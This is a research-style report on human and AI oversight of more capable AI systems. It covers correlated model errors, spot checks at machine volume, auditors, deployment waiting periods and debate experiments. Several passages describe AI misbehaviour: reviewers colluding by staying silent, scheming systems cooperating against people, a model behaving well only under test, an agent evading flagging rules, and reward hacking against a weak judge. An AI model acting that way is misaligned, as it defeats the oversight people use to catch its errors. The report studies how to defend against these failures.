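| Pet | Signal what it wants | The owner's own motives, with cruelty laws as a backstop |
| Farm animal | Produce less when ill | The farmer's interest in its output, and the law |
| Honeyguide | Stop guiding | The hunters' need for honey |

None of these cases depends mainly on the weaker party checking the stronger one. The honeyguide comes closest, but it can check only whether it has been fed.

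Boy kings and wards depend on third parties who are about as able as the person they restrain. A medieval baron could recognise another baron's plot, and a judge can read a guardian's accounts. This protection doesn't require the child or ward to know anything, so it could work even when the stronger party is far more capable than the weaker one. But the third parties must be capable, attentive and unwilling to join in the exploitation. If AI systems surpassed every human, only other AI systems could be equally able third parties. Cotra reports that optimists would reward AI systems for exposing one another's misconduct, while pessimists expect scheming AI systems to cooperate once they are collectively stronger than people. The barons had a reason to expose one another because they were competing for the same guardianship.

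Babies and pets depend mainly on the stronger party's motives for protection. In principle this could work however wide the gap in ability became, since a mother's love doesn't depend on how much her baby understands. A baby doesn't need to verify that love, but people would need good evidence that an AI system cared about them before they handed it control, and the eight-year-old's tests could not provide it.

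## What is a second opinion worth when all the experts were trained alike?

A second opinion is worth little when both experts tend to make the same mistakes, and AI models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similar training and how much from some questions being hard. A person much less able than the AI can still be a more useful reviewer than another AI, but only as long as that person can catch some errors that all the AI systems miss.

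### Borrowed judgement

Modern clients rely on rival experts to watch one another, much as boy kings relied on rival barons. A journal editor who can't judge a paper sends it to other researchers in the field. Doctors set the exams that new doctors must pass to get a licence. Jurors learn from one surgeon whether another was careless, and a company's auditors are accountants themselves.

Peer review, licensing, expert testimony and audit all depend on the judgement of outside experts, so all four would weaken together if an AI system surpassed every human. A hospital could keep its review committee and its auditors, but none of those people could judge the AI's hardest decisions. The only reviewers of comparable ability would be other AI systems, and developers train many of those on overlapping text, with similar methods, and sometimes on one another's output.

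### Many reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If two reviewers are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, so only 1 per cent of errors get past both. Now suppose all reviewers share a blind spot that contains 5 per cent of all errors. Each reviewer still misses 10 per cent overall, but half of those misses are errors that no other reviewer will catch.

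| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second reviewer still catches nearly half of the errors the first missed, but later reviewers catch almost nothing more. The value of the second opinion declines gradually as the reviewers' shared blind spot grows. Two reviewers miss 1.8 per cent of errors if the blind spot covers 1 per cent of them, and 9 per cent if it covers 9 per cent.

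The client can't find the reviewers' shared blind spot by comparing their reports. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and a client could estimate the number of errors in the same way, by counting how many appear on both reviewers' lists. If there are 1,000 errors and two independent reviewers each find 900, about 810 will be on both lists, and 900 × 900 / 810 gives the correct total of 1,000. If the reviewers each find 900 but share a blind spot that hides 50 errors, about 853 will be on both lists and the estimate will be only 950. The reviewers have found 947 between them, so the client concludes that about three errors remain when there are 53.

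### How often AI models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
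| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They needed a measure that would not confuse accuracy with similarity. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. The basic measure is

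(observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance).

The two reviewers with the shared blind spot match on 90.5 per cent of errors, which gives a score of about 0.47 on a scale from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for identical ones. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a mismatch and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other.

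This could happen even if shared blind spots never grew. If the reviewers in the example improved until each missed only 6 per cent of errors, the blind spot would account for five sixths of their misses instead of half. Two of them checking the same work would still miss 5 per cent of errors. Bauer's liability model assumes a trend of this kind.

Similar errors also limit what a client gains by averaging several opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling exactly together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters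 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.3. At 0.2, a hundred are worth 4.8. The comparison with humans may be unfair to the models, because the human figure comes from other research and all well-informed forecasters err together when something unlikely happens.

Taking a majority vote can be less accurate than relying on the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a client who didn't already know the answers could not tell which model to believe.

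### Hard questions or similar models

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data, adjusting for how hard each question was. Much of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. One of the three had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

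Their next experiment pointed the other way. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably shared much of their design and training data, the errors seemed unrelated. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. A question counts as hard if most models fail it, so a weakness shared by a group of very similar models looks like a set of hard questions. The client who compared two reviewers' lists of errors was misled in the same way. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the leaderboard models were fairly independent or so alike that the data could not show their similarity.

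Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They allowed for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was, and gave more weight to joint failures on easy questions, which two able models should both get right. The models still failed together more often than expected, both within and across families. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by three rival companies, were among those that tended to choose the same wrong answers. The study does not identify the cause.

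Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and found that the models are similar but rarely all reject the same person. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), also found that models rarely all fail the same question. All 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3 per cent, and some of those may have been mistakes in the answer key.

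Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, whereas random rankings would have left out only 0.3 per cent. But 20 good human recruiters would also reject many of the same weak applicants, so the 20 per cent figure overstates the harm from shared error.

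If models fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, the client needs a more capable reviewer, but if they do so because of their training, a reviewer of the same ability with different training could help. More copies of the same model won't help much in either case.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers. A judge with no answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it tends to approve answers it would have given. For example, a judge might be able to answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A better model gets those 80 right and ten more, but the judge marks the extra ten as wrong and gives it a score of 80. A worse model gets only 60 right but makes 15 of the same mistakes as the judge, so the judge gives it 75, which puts it 5 points behind the better model instead of 30.

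Kim and colleagues found that judge models on the HELM leaderboard overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Using another company's model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right on 71 per cent of the questions and a larger Llama model right on 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

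Kuai and colleagues found that a judge's approval was less reliable for models that tended to fail where the judge did. They then tried to correct for this in a panel of three judges. A majority vote was right 84.7 per cent of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1 per cent, and also allowing for similarity raised it only to 88.2 per cent. A panel of three left little room to choose independent judges, but the result suggests that measuring similarity is easier than removing its effects.

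### Shared mistakes and deliberate collusion

A reviewer may fail to report an error because it makes the same error and doesn't notice, or because it colludes by choosing to stay silent. Only collusion requires a motive and some way to coordinate. Two copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging a message, since each could work out what the other would do.

Collusion and shared blind spots need different remedies. A reward for reporting errors might break up collusion, as rivalry did among the barons, but it can't help a reviewer see an error it is blind to. A differently trained reviewer could correct a shared error but might still collude if it had something to gain. To tell whether a reviewer missed an error or concealed it, an overseer could show it the same error again without revealing which system made it. If the reviewer then reports the error, its earlier silence was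 not due to a blind spot.

A shared blind spot of 5 per cent lets through 5 per cent of errors, however many reviewers there are, but reviewers that collude can let through any error they choose, so protection could disappear all at once. Studies of leaderboard answers can't show how likely collusion is, because the models had no evident reason to hide anything. Goel and colleagues mention only in passing that similar AI agents might find it easier both to cooperate and to scheme together.

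### Training reviewers to differ

Developers could deliberately train reviewers with different data, designs or goals. The best second reviewer may then be a less accurate one that misses different errors from the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If a second misses 8 per cent, and the first also misses seven in every eight of those, the pair misses 7 per cent. A second reviewer that misses 15 per cent, but independently of the first, brings the total down to 1.5 per cent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) selects a panel by modelling how its members' errors are related.

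Switching to a model from another company removes only a little of the agreement between models. After allowing for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Goel and colleagues found early signs that even Mamba, a quite different design, may not make models differ enough. They say that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem. Gorecki and Hardt got some variety from a single model by rewording the prompt, but this is more likely to correct a careless slip than a false belief.

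A more radical difference in training might work better. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it could not have copied mistakes from human games. It could learn this way because the rules of chess determine who wins. Most expert work has no such clear test of success, and developers usually start by training AI on human writing, including its mistakes.

It is also hard to know whether the attempt has succeeded, because researchers measure shared errors on questions with known answers. Two reviewers might make different mistakes on those questions and still make the same mistake on a problem that no human has solved.

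### Whether human experts will remain

People are one source of reviewers who learned differently from AI systems, and they can help even if they catch fewer errors than an AI reviewer does. The two AI reviewers with the shared blind spot miss 5.3 per cent of errors. Adding a person who catches only 40 per cent of errors, but does so equally often inside and outside the blind spot, lowers this to 3.2 per cent, which is better than ten AI reviewers achieve. If the person catches only 20 per cent, the three miss 4.2 per cent.

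Breast screening offers some evidence that people and AI can work well together. Two radiologists normally read each scan, so a second opinion is routine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors' use of AI, describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. People and software may overlook different cancers, which could explain the higher detection rate, but the trial did not test this.

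This advantage disappears if the person simply follows the AI. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion may repeat its mistakes.

Clients may also stop listening to a human reviewer as the AI improves. Suppose the reviewer objects to 40 per cent of flawed work and 10 per cent of sound work. If 200 of an AI's 1,000 decisions are flawed, the reviewer makes 80 justified objections and 80 mistaken ones. If the AI improves until only ten are flawed, the reviewer makes four justified objections and 99 mistaken ones. The reviewer is as good as before, but a client who checks the objections will now find only about one in 26 justified.

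Human experts may also lose their skill as they come to rely on AI. A Polish study followed 19 doctors who use a camera to look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the doctors began using AI routinely and some after. The doctors found such a growth in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs further testing.

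A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 30.0 per cent after they stopped. The results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

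Both studies followed doctors who had already learned to work without AI, but the supply of independent experts depends more on people who have yet to learn. If hospitals stop giving beginners the routine cases they learn from, few independent experts may be left in a generation, even if today's doctors lose none of their skill.

### The auditors AI companies have agreed to hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026, carried by The Jerusalem Post). They also promised internal controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI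 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

A competent human auditor could check many things unaided, such as whether the promised safety team exists, which systems a model can reach, whether the company ran the tests it describes, and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring software. These checks don't require understanding everything the model can do. The supervisors of AIG and Bear Stearns missed or tolerated problems that were no harder to see.

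Other judgements may be beyond any unaided auditor, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that someone is testing it, or whether a training method it designed has a flaw that no human reviewer can find. The auditor would probably turn to an AI tool, but one from the company under audit may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. A rival's tool would be better, but Kuai and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also tend to fail together.

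The auditors' independence is uncertain too, since the companies will choose them, as banks chose their rating agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of having the audited company pay, along with the expertise and access auditors need. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, but has a commercial interest because Schellman sells AI assessments.

Auditors could reduce the risk of shared errors by recording their own judgement before they consult an AI tool. They could also state in their reports which conclusions they reached themselves and which depend on the tool, so that regulators know where a mistake common to the tool and the audited AI could have gone unnoticed.

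## Can review keep up with an expert that works at machine speed and volume?

People can't read everything that a fast AI system produces, even if they could understand all of it. They can measure how often it makes ordinary mistakes, stop it automatically when something visibly goes wrong, or make it wait. But a rare, serious mistake can get through all these safeguards.

This problem can arise without any difference in skill. Suppose an AI system decides insurance claims exactly as well as an experienced clerk, but it decides 20,000 a day and the clerk can check only 20. The insurer would need 1,000 clerks to check every decision, and would gain little over having those clerks decide the claims themselves.

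### What a spot check finds

Suppose the insurer has one clerk, who checks 20 randomly chosen decisions each day and recognises a bad one half the time. If 1 per cent of the system's 20,000 daily decisions are bad, it makes 200 bad decisions a day, and each check has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing one. The chance that the clerk finds at least one that day is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10 per cent.

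| Share of decisions that are bad | Bad decisions per day | Chance of finding at least one that day | Average wait for the first discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 64% | Under 2 days |
| 1% | 200 | 10% | About 10 days |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1% | About 100 days |
| 0.005% | 1 | 0.05% | More than 5 years |

In every row, the clerk finds only one in 2,000 bad decisions. The clerk still finds common faults because they occur so often. But a single decision that could ruin the insurer also has only a one in 2,000 chance of being found, because the sample is chosen at random, regardless of the stakes.

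An increase in the system's output can cancel the benefit of a better clerk. A clerk who recognised every bad decision they reviewed would catch one in 1,000 of the system's bad decisions, but if the system then doubled its output, that share would fall back to one in 2,000.

Volume can also make deterrence fail abruptly. The overseer in the first section could deter the calculating surgeon only by noticing at least one needless operation in five. With the same gain of $1,000 and penalty of $5,000, our clerk could deter a dishonest agent that made up to 50 decisions a day. At 20,000 a day, the penalty would have to be 2,000 times the gain, or $2 million. Many firms couldn't pay that, and even an honest system that got 1 per cent of its decisions wrong would cost its owner about $200,000 a day in penalties.

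Spot checks are much better at measuring how common a fault is. If the clerk checks 600 decisions and finds nothing wrong, the insurer can be about 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 per cent are bad. The same sample size is enough whether the system makes 20,000 decisions a day or 20 million. But the insurer has to know roughly what share of bad decisions the clerk recognises, and the result doesn't cover faults the clerk could never recognise.

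The clerk could also concentrate on risky decisions. Suppose software flags 200 decisions a day, and these include 80 per cent of the most serious mistakes. A clerk who checked 20 of the flagged decisions would catch 4 per cent of all such mistakes, 80 times as many as with a random sample. This works only if someone can describe in advance what a serious mistake looks like, and a dishonest agent that learned the description could avoid matching it.

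### How quickly output has grown

Claude, which Anthropic develops, now writes 90 per cent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic's engineers produced roughly eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to SmarterX.

If a colleague used to need an hour to read one engineer's daily code, an eightfold increase in that code would take a full working day to read. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) also gives an eightfold increase, but measures it against 2021 to 2024.

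The models have not improved nearly that fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic's research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Reviewers therefore seem to have much more code to read for each improvement in the models, though they may be able to skip code that affects nothing important.

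Even this estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

### How much oversight is needed and how much happens

AI can also help people review, so oversight doesn't have to get worse as output grows. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much oversight AI research needs, how much people can provide, and how much they actually provide. They define the oversight gap as the amount needed minus the amount provided.

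Suppose a laboratory's AI agents produce work that needs 100 hours of review a day. The staff could do 60 hours, but a deadline is near and their managers allow only 40, which leaves an oversight gap of 60 hours. The managers could close 20 hours of the gap by giving reviewers more time, but the other 40 would require more reviewers, better tools or less output. Bear Stearns's supervisors also had unused capacity, since they had seen many of the bank's problems but did little about them.

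Automation can widen this gap. Faster agents produce more experiments and code to review, and faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision to train a new model. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge they gained by writing code themselves.

But agents also leave extensive logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes. Researchers could use the time that agents save them to do more review, although Chan and colleagues note that they might build more capable models instead, which would increase the need for oversight.

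One proposal is for companies to check whether review is keeping up by tracking how much AI-generated work has defects and comparing work that received different levels of oversight. If closely reviewed code had as many defects as similar code that nobody had read, the reviewers would be achieving very little.

### A conference that makes authors explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings and lists 1,665 for 2027. Its organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

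STOC's selection committee has 99 members. They can ask outside reviewers to help, but if they wrote three reviews of every paper themselves, each member would write about 50. The committee therefore limited each author to five papers, made submissions public under the authors' names, and let reviewers use AI to support their own judgement.

STOC also required a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video would take 555 to 833 hours.

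Limiting how many papers each author could submit did not keep the total down, because more people can submit. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, instead link submissions to the supply of reviewers. Each researcher may be an author on at most one paper where no author has published enough to qualify as a reviewer.

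The video addresses volume differently, because AI has not sped up understanding a paper nearly as much as writing one. An AI system might produce 50 papers overnight, but a person still needs time to understand each one well enough to explain it. However, an author could rehearse a script without understanding it, and a recording gives reviewers no chance to ask questions. The rule also excludes work that no human can explain, even if a computer has checked that the proof is correct. That may be acceptable for a conference where people come to learn from one another, but such a rule would do more harm in a hospital if it meant refusing a treatment that worked.

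### Stopping a market without understanding it

Some automated work moves too fast for anyone to review before it does harm. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. In a joint report that September, two American regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash partly to an automated program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value followed the stock market. The program sold faster when trading was busier, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which made trading busier still.

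At 2:45 that afternoon, the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in these futures for five seconds, because further trades threatened to move the price too far. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. The software had no information about why anyone was selling, and regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

The halt worked because the trouble showed immediately in the price, the exchange could stop everyone at once, and a short pause did little harm. It did not protect other markets, where many individual shares kept falling and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but physical harm cannot be undone that way.

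Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed them twice in four days, and critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended the rule that week.

An AI agent could have similar limits, such as an automatic stop if it deletes more than 100 files in a minute. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that an agent's small mistakes can spread quickly across many computer systems. Data & Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* points out that approval prompts and pause buttons help only if a user recognises the mistake in time. An automatic limit doesn't depend on the user's judgement, but it catches only harm that shows up as an unusual number, so it would miss an agent that changed one important figure in a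 company's accounts.

### Making each new model wait

Reviewers would also have more time if AI development slowed down. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

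Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which it may extend. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace with rivals.

The spot-check arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a reviewer could learn in these periods. A reviewer who checks 20 decisions a day and finds nothing wrong could be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 2.1 per cent are bad after 14 days, 0.5 per cent after 60 days and 0.3 per cent after 90. More time helps the reviewer measure common faults, but even after 90 days they could easily miss one that appears once in 100,000 decisions. METR's 11-week study would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, although it measured the pace of research and did not test whether a model was safe.

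One objection is that the delay would be far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, supposes for the sake of argument that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add up to only 12 weeks.

A company waiting to use a new model would keep working with its old one, so the wait would delay its research by less than the wait's full length. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 150. Once it is allowed to use the new model, it can make up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days, so the wait delays it by only 12 days.

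Delays can add up over several generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Both forecasts use models from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent.

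Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A waiting period also needs a clear rule about which models it covers, or a company could avoid it by improving its model in many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would file a digital fingerprint of the new version with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The auditor could check the dates without understanding the model, but would need access to the company's computer records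 to find out whether anyone had secretly used it early.

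## What happens in experiments when a weaker judge supervises a stronger AI?

In experiments, the right kind of help often lets a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI better, but the gains are usually modest, and the judge is less likely to succeed as the gap in ability widens. This decline looks gradual across the gaps researchers have tested, but none of those was as wide as the gap between people and a superhuman AI would be.

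A waiting period gives reviewers more time, but they still have to recognise a bad answer. The field studies of human experts could compare only a few levels of knowledge, but in experiments with AI, researchers can choose both the judge and the system it judges, and can use questions whose answers they already know.

These experiments mostly use three designs. In a debate, two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, picks one. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a strong model learns from those labels. In sandwiching, researchers test whether non-experts working with an AI can match experts.

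### Hearing both sides

In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not, but they helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument. A superhuman AI would reason better than its judge as well as having read more, so help with checking arguments matters more for supervising it.

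Two newer studies used human judges who already held beliefs about the subject, many of them false. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half the judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o in the first study and of Claude Opus 4.5 in the second. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

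| Study | Help | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. The comparison favors debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time, and few real advisers are wrong that often. In the COVID-19 study, an adviser who argued against a judge's correct answer changed the judge's mind in about half of cases. An adviser who chose its own side and was usually right would mislead judges much less often. The studies are therefore best read as evidence that hearing both sides protects people from an adviser who is persuasive and often wrong.

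The larger gain, in the second study, also needs careful interpretation. The judges began below 50 per cent because many of them held false beliefs about the topic. If the debate had only made them doubt those beliefs and guess, their score would still have risen to 50 per cent, which would account for more than half of the improvement.

Judges had some idea of when they were right. Carro and colleagues found that 61 per cent of verdicts after a debate were correct, rising to 75 per cent among the 28 per cent of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for closer study. Groups also did better than individuals, reaching 65 per cent, when members voted separately and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the question before voting did not improve accuracy further.

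### When the judge is a weaker AI

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, possibly by chance, and that of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, fell from 72 to 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

One tentative explanation is that debate works best when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters, because a judge almost as able has little to gain from them and a much weaker judge can't evaluate their arguments. But the human judges benefited from debate even though they probably faced the widest gap in ability.

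Elasky and colleagues offer a more precise explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed that answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how much better the judge did when it heard both copies than when it heard only the defence, on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

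| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (may be chance) |
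| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |

The gap in solving ability does not explain when the critic helped, since it helped across the two widest gaps and the narrowest. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and a judge that could never have written the program can still work through that input. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis.

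When the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

All these judges faced models that had not been trained against them. In training, a model produces many answers and learns which ones its judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, and the model in training soon did better than that.

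When the judge saw only the proposed solution, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not decline after its peak.

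The model's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when a program marked the answers against an answer key. The critic recovered 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. The more stable verdicts matter more in practice than this gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

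Kenton and colleagues also tested an even weaker judge. The model learned to fool this judge sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this.

Critics can fool judges too. In early trials the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic learned to write more and more, and it won almost every time. The researchers solved this by limiting its statements to 150 words. That may be too few to explain a complicated flaw, and a more capable AI may produce flaws of that kind.

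### Checking the AI or deferring to it

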